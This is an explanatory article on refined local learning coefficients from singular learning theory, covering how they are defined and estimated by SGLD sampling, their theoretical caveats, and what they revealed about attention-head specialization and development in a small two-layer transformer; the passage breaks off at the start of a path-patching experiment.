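# Refined local learning coefficients for attention heads and data subsets

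## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The refined local learning coefficient measures how much information one part of a trained neural network holds, or how much the network holds about one kind of data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* and used it to follow the parts of a small language model through training. This measure refines the older local learning coefficient (LLC), which gives one number for the whole network. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions.

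A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average penalty for these predictions on a given distribution of data. The penalty is larger when the model assigns less probability to the actual next token. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps that lower the loss. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. The models discussed here are transformers, which have attention heads that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head has its own query, key, value and output weights. The query and key weights determine which earlier tokens the head takes information from, and the value and output weights determine what information it moves.

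A loss curve shows that a network is improving, but not whether one attention head changed or all of them did, or whether the gain was on code or prose. A single complexity score for the whole network, such as the local learning coefficient (LLC), can detect changes that the loss curve doesn't show, but it also doesn't identify the heads or the kind of data involved. Refined LLCs are an attempt to identify both. Their definition is based on that of the LLC, and they share its weaknesses.

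### Volume and bits

In most networks, one can change some weights, or some combinations of weights, without changing the loss. For example, in a network with ReLU units, dividing one layer's weights and biases by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten does not change the output. Degeneracy is the extent of this freedom, and the LLC measures it by volume.

Take a checkpoint $w^*$ and a small ball of weights around it. Let $\mathrm{vol}(t)$ be the volume of those weights in the ball whose loss is within $t$ of the checkpoint's. As the tolerance $t$ shrinks, so does the volume, roughly as $c\,t^{\lambda}$ for some constant $c$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC:

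$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \left[ \frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)} \right]$$

The exact law has an extra logarithmic factor in some cases, which drops out in the limit. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets the exponent in terms of bits. Specifying a region of volume $\mathrm{vol}(t)$ inside a ball of volume $B$ takes $\log_2(B/\mathrm{vol}(t))$ bits, so halving an already small loss tolerance $t$ requires $\lambda$ more bits. Near a checkpoint with an LLC of 100, specifying the weights twice as precisely, as measured by the loss, requires 100 more bits.

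A network with one weight makes the definition concrete.

- If the excess loss is $w^2$, it stays within $t$ as long as $|w| \le \sqrt{t}$. The volume is $2\sqrt{t}$, halving $t$ divides it by $\sqrt{2}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$.
- If the excess loss is $w^4$, the volume is $2t^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. The weight still matters, but the loss is so flat near the bottom that its value needs less precision.
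- If the loss ignores the weight, the volume does not depend on $t$ and $\lambda = 0$.

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, these contributions add. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) gives the example $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$, whose LLC is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1$. The contributions may not add when weights interact. For example, the product $w_1^2 w_2^4$ has an LLC of only $1/4$.

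A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction. Each of its $d$ parameters then contributes one half to the LLC, so $\lambda = d/2$ at every minimum. In a singular model, the LLC can be far lower and can differ between minima. In both cases, the LLC does not depend on how steep the loss is. An excess loss of $100w^2$ has the same exponent as $w^2$, because the factor of 100 only changes the constant $c$.

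The complexity that the LLC measures depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived model that has a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and computes $w^8 f_1 + (1 - w^8) f_2$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The LLC is $1/2$ where the model computes the identity and $1/16$ where it computes the table, so by this measure the table is simpler. They conjecture that real networks are less pathological.

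### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute a volume in millions of dimensions directly. The estimator of Lau and colleagues replaces it with an average loss:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*) \right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the local posterior, a probability distribution over weights near the checkpoint that favours low loss and small displacement:

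$$p(w) \propto \exp\left( -n\beta\, \ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert w - w^* \rVert^2 \right)$$

The inverse temperature $n\beta$ sets how much the loss affects the distribution, and the localization strength $\gamma$ sets how tightly the distribution is concentrated around the checkpoint. If the landscape is degenerate, random displacements increase the loss only slightly, so the estimate is low.

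The one-weight examples show why the product comes out as the exponent. Leave $\gamma$ aside for a moment. Under a density proportional to $\exp(-n\beta w^2)$ the average of $w^2$ is $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $1/2$. With $w^4$ the same calculation gives $1/4$, and an unused weight gives 0. Now put $\gamma$ back. For an excess loss of $aw^2$ the result becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n\beta a}{n\beta a + \gamma/2}$$

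which falls short of one half whenever the pull toward the checkpoint is not small beside the curvature. The theoretical LLC ignores steepness, then, but an estimate with a sizeable $\gamma$ does not quite.

Lau and colleagues sample weights from the local posterior using stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise and a pull back toward the starting weights. One chain runs as follows.

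1. Start at the checkpoint, $w = w^*$.
2. Draw a random batch of $m$ examples and compute the loss $\ell_m(w)$ and its gradient.
3. Move the weights by $\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[\gamma (w^* - w) - n\beta \nabla \ell_m(w)\right] + \eta$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise of variance $\epsilon$. The first term pulls back to the checkpoint, the second lowers the loss, and the noise keeps the chain exploring.
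4. Record the batch loss and return to step 2, ideally discarding the early records until the loss has levelled off.
5. Average the recorded losses, over several chains if possible, subtract the checkpoint's own loss and multiply by $n\beta$.

Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, but the settings are hard to choose. Lau and colleagues report that a chain that is too short, or whose steps are too small, doesn't converge and gives too low a value, while steps that are too large make the computation diverge. A chain can also move into a region of lower loss than the checkpoint and return a negative LLC. Raising $\gamma$ prevents this, but too strong a pull masks the geometry that the chain is meant to measure. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a different measure of local volume, objects that SGLD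 chains need many passes through the data to converge and that the localizing term is ad hoc.

### From Watanabe's theory to stages of training

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe defined the learning coefficient in 2001, for a model's whole parameter space, and built singular learning theory around it. Its central formula concerns the free energy of a region of weights, a quantity that is lower the more probability Bayesian inference gives to the region. After $n$ samples the free energy is approximately

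$$n \cdot \text{loss} + \lambda \log n$$

With few samples, a region with low $\lambda$ can have more posterior probability than a region with lower loss. As $n$ grows, the loss term dominates, and the probability may shift suddenly to a region with lower loss and higher $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues defined a local version of the coefficient for the neighbourhood of one set of weights and made it computable for large networks.

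Hoogland and colleagues then asked whether ordinary training shows anything like these jumps. The theorem covers Bayesian inference on growing samples and doesn't directly cover gradient descent, so they treat the link as an analogy. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million weights on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text. At each checkpoint they ran 20 chains of 200 steps, which took around 200 hours in total on one A100 graphics processor. They smoothed the resulting LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever it went flat. This gave five stages, LM1 to LM5, and they looked separately for what the model was learning in each.

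| Stage | Training steps | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Bigrams: predicting the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or more tokens, and the use of token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which predict B after A when A B occurred earlier in the text |
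| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The match is based on measurements that do not involve the LLC. Near the end of LM1, the model's predictions come closest to pure bigram statistics. Deleting the position information barely changes the loss until the boundary between LM1 and LM2, but raises it afterwards. During LM4, two second-layer heads begin to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and the model's predictions of late tokens in a text start to improve relative to those of early ones. Four more runs, with different random starting weights and batch orders, also showed LM1 to LM4, though LM5 split further in three of the five runs. The boundaries depend on choices such as the amount of smoothing and the spacing of checkpoints.

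### How far the whole-network numbers can be trusted

Deep linear networks offer the best test of the estimates, because Miki Aoyagi has derived their exact learning coefficients. These networks multiply their input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinearity in between. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 of them, with roughly a thousand to 100 million weights, and their estimates tracked the theoretical values across the whole range. The estimates stayed accurate when they started from trained weights instead of a known minimum. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, whereas each estimate is for one solution, but Lau and colleagues expect the difference to be small. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) have since derived exact formulas for nonlinear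 networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs.

No such formula exists for transformers trained on text, so the evidence there is indirect. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared LLC estimates with how far a model can be compressed before its loss rises too much. They argue that rounding the weights to a grid does little harm as long as a grid cell fits inside the low-loss region around the checkpoint. A higher LLC means a smaller region, which requires a finer grid, and the number of bits needed per weight is about $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/t)$ for a loss tolerance $t$.

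Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and at training steps from 2,000 to 90,000. At each checkpoint they rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values, and searched for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5. That number increased with the estimated LLC. The relation was close to a straight line over a wide range of checkpoints, with $R^2$ of 0.98 or more, although the fits exclude checkpoints outside that range. The relation was less clear for other forms of compression. When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed the LLC but levelled off late in training for the largest model. Removing whole attention heads gave curves too jagged to compare.

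This is weaker support than an $R^2$ of 0.98 suggests. Both quantities mostly rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the rounding threshold against the training step gives curves of much the same shape. Any other quantity that grew steadily over training might have fitted about as well. The experiment does show that the estimates at this scale are not mere noise.

Urdshals and colleagues list the absolute values of their estimates as unrealistic, because they came out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. They ran four chains of 100 steps for models of a billion weights or more, while the linear networks had 10,000 to 50,000 steps each, though those steps were much smaller. Longer chains would take a lot of computing time, since one estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight model already took about 3.5 hours on an H200 processor. The estimates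 also shift with the inverse temperature, although in theory it should cancel out. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare only checkpoints of a single model under fixed settings. Wang and colleagues similarly trust the order of two estimates more than their size. Even that is a working belief, because the theory also assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum of the loss, and checkpoints from the middle of training usually are not.

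### Why one number was not enough

Most of this work comes from Timaeus, an AI safety research organization founded to work on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, the study of networks through how they change during training. The stages in the small transformer showed how little a whole-network LLC reveals about what is changing inside the model. During LM3 the coefficient falls, so by this measure the model becomes simpler while its previous-token heads are forming. Hoogland and colleagues could only suggest that interaction between heads might be the reason. They also expected only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to be visible in the curve. To learn what each stage consisted of, they had to devise separate tests for bigrams, positions and each type of head, which requires knowing in advance what to look for.

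Wang and colleagues wanted a measurement that would show by itself which part of the network was changing and which data was shaping it. They hoped that tracking each head's complexity this way might eventually replace the slow work of analyzing heads one by one.

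## Restricting the coefficient to some weights or some data

A refined LLC uses the same volume definition as the LLC, except that only some of the weights vary, the loss is computed on a different kind of text, or both.

### The definition

Split the network's weights into two groups, $W = U \times V$. The group $V$ holds the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and $U$ holds all the others. The checkpoint splits the same way, into $w^* = (u^*, v^*)$. Then choose a data distribution $q'$, which may differ from the training distribution $q$, and write $\ell'$ for the average loss on $q'$. Wang and colleagues freeze $u^*$ and measure how much room the component has:

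$$\mathrm{vol}(t) = \text{volume of } \{\, v \in B : |\ell'(u^*, v) - \ell'(u^*, v^*)| < t \,\}$$

Here $B$ is a neighbourhood of $v^*$ small enough that no setting in it has a lower loss on $q'$ than the checkpoint. The refined LLC is the exponent at which this volume shrinks with $t$. Its name depends on the choice of $V$ and $q'$:

- With one component as $V$ and the training data as $q'$, this is the weight-refined (or weight-restricted) LLC.
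- With all the weights as $V$ and other data as $q'$, it is the data-refined (or data-restricted) LLC.
- With one component and other data, it is refined in both ways. For an attention head and a distribution of code, it is the number of extra bits needed to specify the head's weights when the tolerance on the code loss halves and the rest of the network stays as it is.

With all the weights and the training data, the original LLC comes back.

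The second distribution can be any text, and Wang and colleagues used code from GitHub, children's stories, scientific abstracts and several human languages. The second distribution can also be the output of another model. To isolate simple patterns, they used a one-layer transformer as the source of the data and replaced the usual loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from that model's predictions to the network's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two agree.

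### Two changes to the sampler

The local posterior keeps its form, but it now covers only $v$, and its loss is computed on $q'$ with $u^*$ frozen. In the SGLD chain, the gradient and noise are applied only to the weights in $V$, and every batch comes from $q'$, both for the gradients and for the averaged losses.

Wang and colleagues set $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$, with a step size of 0.001. They ran four chains of 200 steps and discarded none of the early records. The earlier study of training stages had used $n\beta = 23$. When Wang and colleagues computed whole-network curves on other datasets, the fall in the LLC that marks stage LM3 began about 1,000 steps earlier on some of them. They thought the new $n\beta$ was a more likely cause than the data.

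### Parts do not add up to the whole

The coefficients of the heads can't be treated as shares of the network's total. Three small loss functions from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show why. Each has its minimum at the origin.

| Loss | One weight free | The other weight free | Both free |
|---|---|---|---|
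| $(u+v)^2$ | $u$: 1/2 | $v$: 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $u^2v^2$ | $u$: 0 | $v$: 0 | 1/2 |
| $(y+x^2)^2$ | $x$: 1/4 | $y$: 1/2 | 1/2 |

In $(u+v)^2$, a change in $u$ can cancel a change in $v$, so the region where the loss is below $t$ is a strip whose width shrinks as $\sqrt{t}$, and the pair has a coefficient of 1/2. With $v$ frozen at zero, the loss is $u^2$, which also has a coefficient of 1/2. The two weights share a single constraint, and each restricted coefficient includes its full contribution.

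The loss $u^2v^2$ has the opposite problem. It arises from a model that computes $a + b - ab$ at $a = b = 1$, with $u = a - 1$ and $v = b - 1$. Setting either $a$ or $b$ to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0, so each weight is a backup for the other. With $v$ frozen at zero, $u$ can take any value without changing the loss, so its coefficient is 0. With both free, the loss is below $t$ where $|uv| < \sqrt{t}$. The area of this region shrinks as $\sqrt{t}\log(1/t)$, so the coefficient is 1/2. A head with a low weight-refined LLC may therefore be important in combination with another head.

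The joint loss $(y+x^2)^2$ depends only on $y + x^2$, so its coefficient is 1/2. Freezing $y$ at zero leaves $x^4$, whose coefficient is 1/4. Curvature alone cannot determine a restricted coefficient. Here, $x^4$ has no curvature at the origin, so counting curved directions would give 0.

Ji and colleagues prove that, for exactly quadratic losses, the estimate for a group of components is at most the sum of the estimates for its members. This inequality fails for $u^2v^2$, where the joint value exceeds the sum. So without knowing how two heads interact, one cannot infer their joint coefficient from their separate ones, or even tell whether it is above or below their sum.

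### Constraints, effect size and steepness

A restricted coefficient also doesn't measure how much a component matters. Suppose a model's output is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean $s\theta$, and training has set $\theta = 1$. The divergence from the trained model is $\frac{1}{2}s^2(\theta - 1)^2$, so the coefficient is 1/2 for any nonzero $s$. Setting $\theta$ to zero gives a divergence of $s^2/2$, which is 0.005 for $s = 0.1$ and 50 for $s = 10$.

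The estimate, unlike the coefficient, also depends on steepness, as the one-weight example with $\gamma$ showed. For a quadratic loss in many weights, with curvature $\mu_i$ (the second derivative of the loss) in direction $i$, the same exact average over the local posterior gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i + \gamma}$$

As $n\beta$ grows, the contribution of every curved direction approaches 1/2, but at the 2024 settings it still depends on the curvature. A direction of curvature 10 contributes $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 300/500 = 0.30$, and a direction of curvature 40 contributes $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 1200/1400 = 0.43$. The steeper direction contributes more although both impose exactly one constraint. In very flat directions, the contribution is nearly proportional to the curvature.

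A real chain takes steps of finite size, which strengthens the dependence on steepness. Ji and colleagues derive the expected result for a quadratic loss and exact gradients. The last column below gives the result of their formula for 200 steps of size 0.001.

| Curvature | Limiting value | Exact average | Chain of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
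| 40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 2.33 |

In steep directions each step overshoots, and above a curvature of about 127 the chain diverges. Wang and colleagues report that the largest curvature of their whole network reached about 5,000 during training, though it was usually much lower, and the curvature for a single head may be smaller. Still, the quadratic formula is only a guide to how the settings affect an estimate and does not fully describe what their chains did.

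### Whether the coefficient can differ between kinds of text

Wang and colleagues interpret a head's coefficient on code as the information its weights hold about the patterns in code. But if the training data also contain those patterns, the limiting coefficient may not change when code replaces ordinary text. Ji and colleagues show that it cannot change if two conditions hold.

1. The loss is the average KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions to those of the altered network. On every input this loss is zero at the checkpoint and never negative.
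2. The two data distributions $P$ and $Q$ have a bounded density ratio: $0 < b \le dQ/dP \le B < \infty$ for some constants $b$ and $B$. Every context is then at least $b$ times and at most $B$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$.

Write $K_P$ and $K_Q$ for the two average losses. Because the divergence is non-negative on each input, reweighting the inputs gives

$$b\,K_P \le K_Q \le B\,K_P$$

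for every setting of the weights near the checkpoint. The region where $K_Q < t$ therefore contains the region where $K_P < t/B$ and lies inside the region where $K_P < t/b$. Constant factors in the tolerance do not affect the exponent, so the two coefficients are equal.

The estimates can still differ because they depend on steepness. Suppose a head's weights affect a pattern that is four times as common in code as in ordinary text, and the curvature in some direction comes entirely from that pattern. The curvature might then be 10 on ordinary text and 40 on code, which raises the exact average from 0.30 to 0.43 even though the head is no more constrained. Under the two conditions, every difference between data-refined estimates is of this kind and comes from the sampler's finite settings.

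Two data distributions can give different limiting coefficients when one lacks something that the other contains. Ji and colleagues describe a component whose output is $a\,m + b\,g$, where $m$ depends on the position in the text and $g$ on some feature of the context. If the feature never occurs in a synthetic dataset, the data do not constrain the weight $b$, and the coefficient is 1/2. On richer text, where the feature occurs and is uncorrelated with position, the data determine both weights and the coefficient is 1. The density ratio is unbounded because contexts with the feature have probability zero in the synthetic data.

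If code makes up a fixed share of the training distribution, half of the inequality holds, because the training loss is at least that share times the code loss. With the divergence as the loss, the coefficient on code can't exceed the coefficient on the training data. Yet Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would score higher on code, because code is full of repeated syntax and variable names. A sampler can return a higher score on code, but it would reflect how often the patterns occur and how steeply they raise the loss. It could not mean that the head satisfies more constraints on code than on all the training data.

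The argument does not exactly cover the measurements, which used the ordinary next-token loss on real code. The rise in that loss equals the divergence only if the text follows the checkpoint's own predictions. Otherwise, moving the weights can improve some predictions, and the inequality may fail. The density condition is also hard to check for contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, because few of them occur in two separate datasets. Still, the argument shows that a higher score on code cannot simply be assumed to mean more information about code.

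### From a high score on code to specialization in code

When one induction head scored higher on code than another, Wang and colleagues inferred that it was specialized to patterns common in code, and then looked for independent evidence by ablation. The inference from the score alone needs three premises:

- the estimates are in the same order as the true coefficients;
- the difference is not merely the result of a steeper loss;
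- the checkpoint is near a minimum of the loss on code.

Wang and colleagues trust the ordering as a working belief, and theory gives it only limited support. For the estimator to be unbiased as the amount of data $n$ grows, *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) requires that the checkpoint be a local minimum and that $\beta$ shrink as $1/\log n$, so that $n\beta$ keeps growing. Wang and colleagues instead fixed $n\beta$ at 30. Existing proofs that SGLD converges also assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, or a similar condition, and this assumption fails even for deep linear networks with two or more layers.

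Support for the ordering therefore comes from experiments on networks with known coefficients. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks of up to about 100 million weights and found that the samplers could recover real local information. The best was a version of SGLD that rescales the steps for each weight by the recent size of its gradients, whereas Wang and colleagues used ordinary SGLD. These tests used whole networks on a regression task, so extending their results to comparisons between transformer heads on code is a considerable extrapolation.

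Even when both heads are evaluated on the same code, a uniformly steeper loss can reverse the order of their scores under the quadratic formula. Suppose one head has 10 directions of curvature 10 and another has 40 directions of curvature 1. At the 2024 settings, the exact averages are 3.0 and 2.6. If the loss becomes four times as steep in every direction, they rise to 4.3 and 7.5, which reverses the order with no change in what either head computes. Repeating the comparison at several values of $n\beta$ would show whether an ordering is this fragile.

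The premise about the minimum is doubtful for code in particular. Even a fully trained network minimizes its loss on the whole mixture of training text, and at that point the pull from code may balance an opposite pull from prose. Take a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(u - b)^2$ on code and a checkpoint at $u = 0$, so that the best value for code is a distance $b$ away. Ji and colleagues calculate that the estimate is

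$$\frac{n\beta}{2(n\beta + \gamma)} - \frac{(n\beta)^2 b^2 (n\beta + 2\gamma)}{2(n\beta + \gamma)^2}$$

With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$, the estimate is about $0.065 - 3.66\,b^2$. It is 0.065 at the minimum, less than half that at a distance of 0.1, and negative beyond about 0.13. A negative estimate is clearly wrong, since a true coefficient is never negative. An estimate that is too low but still positive is more troubling, because it shows no sign of the error. For example, two heads may have the same curvature on code, and one may score lower only because its weights are further from their best values for code.

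Using the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss would remove this objection, since the checkpoint is then an exact minimum on any data. But with this loss, the limiting coefficients are equal whenever the density ratios between data distributions are bounded, so either choice of loss is a problem for a literal reading of data refinement.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, offer a different reply to the objection about minima. They decompose the distribution of text into modes, patterns that link a set of contexts to likely continuations and can be ranked by strength. In the Pile, one strong mode links "in response" and "in order" to the next token "to", and another predicts closing brackets. Dropping the weak modes leaves a simplified distribution. They prove that if the model's log-probabilities and gradients hardly depend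 on the dropped modes anywhere the chain goes, then estimates on the true and simplified distributions are close. They argue that, in practice, the estimate concerns the patterns the model has learned. A checkpoint from the middle of training is unlikely to minimize the loss on all text, but it may well be near a minimum for those patterns.

They don't regard the question as settled, and their theorem requires a fairly flat loss, with curvature below $\gamma/(n\beta)$ throughout the region that the chain visits. The settings used on a 6.9-billion-weight model, $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, give a limit of 30, but they cite a small image network whose largest curvature was 150. The 2024 settings lower the limit to about 6.7, while Wang and colleagues found a peak curvature of 5,000 in their whole network. So for these measurements, the reply is a plausible but unproven explanation.

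If it is right, it also changes what the inverse temperature means. Chen and Murfet describe $n\beta$ as a resolution dial, with only strong patterns affecting the estimate at low values and rarer ones also affecting it at higher values. A head's score on code would then depend on which code patterns the model has learned and how common they are. The score would not measure everything the head has learned about code, but it would be close to what people usually mean when they call a head specialized.

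## What refined coefficients showed in a two-layer language model

Wang and colleagues computed refined LLCs for all sixteen attention heads of a small transformer and compared the results with what the heads do. They used the model and training run in which Hoogland and colleagues had found stages LM1 to LM5, so they could compare each head's curve with those stages. The work appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

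The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and, unlike most transformers, no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Its vocabulary has 5,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues trained it for about 50,000 steps, with 100 texts per step, and trained three more models the same way from different random seeds. They name each head by its layer and position, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer.

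### Assigning types from behaviour

To find out whether the curves reflect what the heads do, Wang and colleagues needed labels that did not depend on the curves. For most heads they used ablation:

1. Replace the head's output with its average over the dataset (a mean ablation) and measure the loss on 100,000 training samples.
2. Collect the 1,000 tokens whose loss rises most, along with the head's attention pattern at each one.
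3. Check each token for four kinds of pattern, in a fixed order: induction patterns, Dyck patterns, skip n-grams and n-grams. A Dyck pattern is a closing bracket or quotation mark that matches an earlier opening one, or the second half of a pair such as "neither … nor". A skip n-gram is a phrase with a gap, such as "prevent … from", and an n-gram is a phrase without one.
4. Label the head by the pattern that explains the most tokens, and read through examples by hand.

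Hoogland and colleagues had already identified the previous-token and induction heads from their attention patterns. Head 0:5 is called the "current-token head" because it attends almost entirely to the current token, although its purpose is still unclear. The remaining heads are multigram heads.

| Type | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | none |
| Current-token | 0:5 | none |
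| Induction | none | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram, mainly Dyck patterns | 0:7 | 1:3, 1:5 |
| Other multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 |

Some labels are better supported than others. Dyck patterns explain 98% of the tokens for 1:5, but 43% for 1:3 and only 23% for 0:7, where the label relies partly on reading examples. Wang and colleagues also compiled the phrasal verbs in the list of skip n-grams by hand, by looking through the affected tokens.

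They used the same tokens to estimate how many multigrams each head had memorized, by counting the distinct Dyck patterns, skip n-grams and n-grams among them. This count measures variety within a sample of 1,000 tokens, so a head that had memorized 5,000 multigrams could not score above 1,000.

### Heads that start alike and diverge

The heads' weight-refined curves look similar early in training and then diverge. Heads of the same type tend to have curves with similar heights, shapes and peak times. Among the layer 1 heads, those with higher final values tend to have memorized more multigrams, while the induction and bracket-matching heads have lower values. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a measure of information, because a general rule for copying or closing brackets should take fewer bits to specify than a long list of phrases. But layer 1 has only six multigram heads, and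 the number of multigrams counted is a rough proxy for what they have memorized.

The curves may also help explain why the whole network's LLC falls during stage LM3 even though previous-token heads are forming. In all four training runs, the coefficients of the multigram heads start to fall after LM2, so simplification in these heads could offset growth elsewhere. However, the coefficients of separate heads do not sum to the network's total.

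Wang and colleagues joined each head's curve on the Pile to its curve on GitHub code and ran four clustering algorithms on the results, without using the heads' labels. In layer 1, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four clusters, the multigram heads split into three pairs. One pair was 1:3 and 1:5, the two heads that specialize in Dyck patterns. The other two pairs, 1:0 with 1:4 and 1:1 with 1:2, did not correspond to any obvious difference in behaviour.

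The clustering was less clear in layer 0. With two clusters, the current-token head, the previous-token heads and multigram head 0:0 formed one group, and the other multigram heads the second. With three clusters, either 0:5 or 0:0 left the first group, depending on the algorithm. In both cases the previous-token heads still shared a cluster with a head of another type. Wang and colleagues state that the clusters coincide with the types, but these layer 0 groupings support only a looser match. The mismatch for 0:0 is partly understandable because it behaved unusually for a multigram head, spreading its attention over the spaces in the preceding text at step 8,500.

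With only eight curves per layer, a good match can arise by luck. A random split of eight heads into a pair and a group of six has a 1 in 28 chance of pairing the two induction heads. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, and three standard measures of cluster quality gave no useful guidance, which they attribute partly to the small number of curves. However, the clusters hardly changed when they rescaled the curves to remove differences in height and spread, so the shapes of the curves contain information about the groups.

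Most of the clustering results also used code curves, so they do not show what weight refinement can do without data refinement. One algorithm, which compares only the shapes of curves, did work best on the Pile curves alone, but it was worse at finding the finer divisions among the layer 1 multigram heads.

### Two induction heads on code

When Wang and colleagues computed the coefficients on GitHub code instead of the Pile, the induction heads had higher coefficients and the layer 1 multigram heads had lower ones. They had predicted both changes, and expected the multigram heads' coefficients to fall because code contains few of the phrases common in prose. For the whole network, most other datasets gave curves that looked like the Pile curve shifted up or down, and only the programming languages gave a clearly different shape.

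The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, ended training with almost the same coefficient on the Pile, but 1:6 had a much higher one than 1:7 on code. To check whether 1:6 specializes in code, Wang and colleagues looked at the tokens whose loss rose most when they ablated each head. The examples for 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7.

These examples fit a specialization in code, but they are a weak test of it. They come from the training data and show which kinds of token each head affects most, not how much either head contributes to predictions on code. One could measure that by ablating each head in turn on code and on prose and comparing the rises in loss. The difference could also come from a steeper loss on code or a checkpoint away from the minimum on code, and a few examples with punctuation can't rule out either.

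The evidence on timing is stronger. On code, the curve for head 1:7 rises and peaks several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. To test whether the heads form at different times, Wang and colleagues used the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. A more negative score means the model makes better use of the earlier text. With one induction head ablated, the model relies mostly on the other to use earlier text, so the score then shows when the remaining head forms.

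With head 1:7 ablated, the in-context learning score fell at about the time the code curve for head 1:6 peaked. With 1:6 ablated, it fell at about the time of the peak for 1:7. When the weights of both heads were allowed to vary together, the joint coefficient peaked as the score without ablation finished falling. The score does not involve the sampler, so a sampling error would be unlikely to produce the same order of events. However, the match is about when the two heads develop, so it gives little support to the claim that 1:6 specializes in code.

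### A circuit for nested brackets

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to look for cooperation between the two layers. A single head can predict a simple skip n-gram, but longer or more structured patterns may need several heads. Up to about LM3, the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model, so they reasoned that any cooperation on complex multigrams would develop around then and might displace some of the simple multigrams the heads had already learned.

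To test this, they used their one-layer transformer as a reference for simple multigrams, since it can't combine heads from different layers. They computed each head's coefficient against this reference and compared it with the coefficient on the Pile.

The two sets of curves were similar at first and began to separate around LM3. The coefficients of the layer 0 multigram heads against the reference started to fall, while those of the layer 1 heads kept rising. The layer 1 multigram heads' coefficients also fell in LM5, but much less. The large falls for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads were easy to explain, because these heads had helped with simple multigrams early in training and later took on other roles. The falls for the layer 0 multigram heads were surprising, because ablations indicated that these heads were involved in multigrams throughout training.

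The falls in the estimates could have more than one cause. After LM3, the two-layer model makes predictions that the one-layer model can't match, so its checkpoints are probably moving away from the minimum of this loss. As the quadratic example showed, an estimate can fall this way without any change in curvature. This might explain a general decline, but it is less clear why it would affect the layer 0 multigram heads so much more than those in layer 1.

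The affected tokens, however, suggest that some multigrams moved between layers. At step 8,500, the end of LM3, head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, and 0:0 helped only where "ago" completes a word, as in "Santiago". Head 0:7 changed even more. Ablating it at step 8,500 affected word fragments such as those in "Fitzgerald" and "transient", but ablating it at the end of training affected many of the same brackets and quotation marks as ablating 1:5.

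Wang and colleagues therefore proposed that layer 0 multigram heads had begun to pass information to 1:5 and other layer 1 heads. They tested this by path patching, which changes only the information that travels along one route through the network. On synthetic sentences with parentheses, they proceeded as follows:

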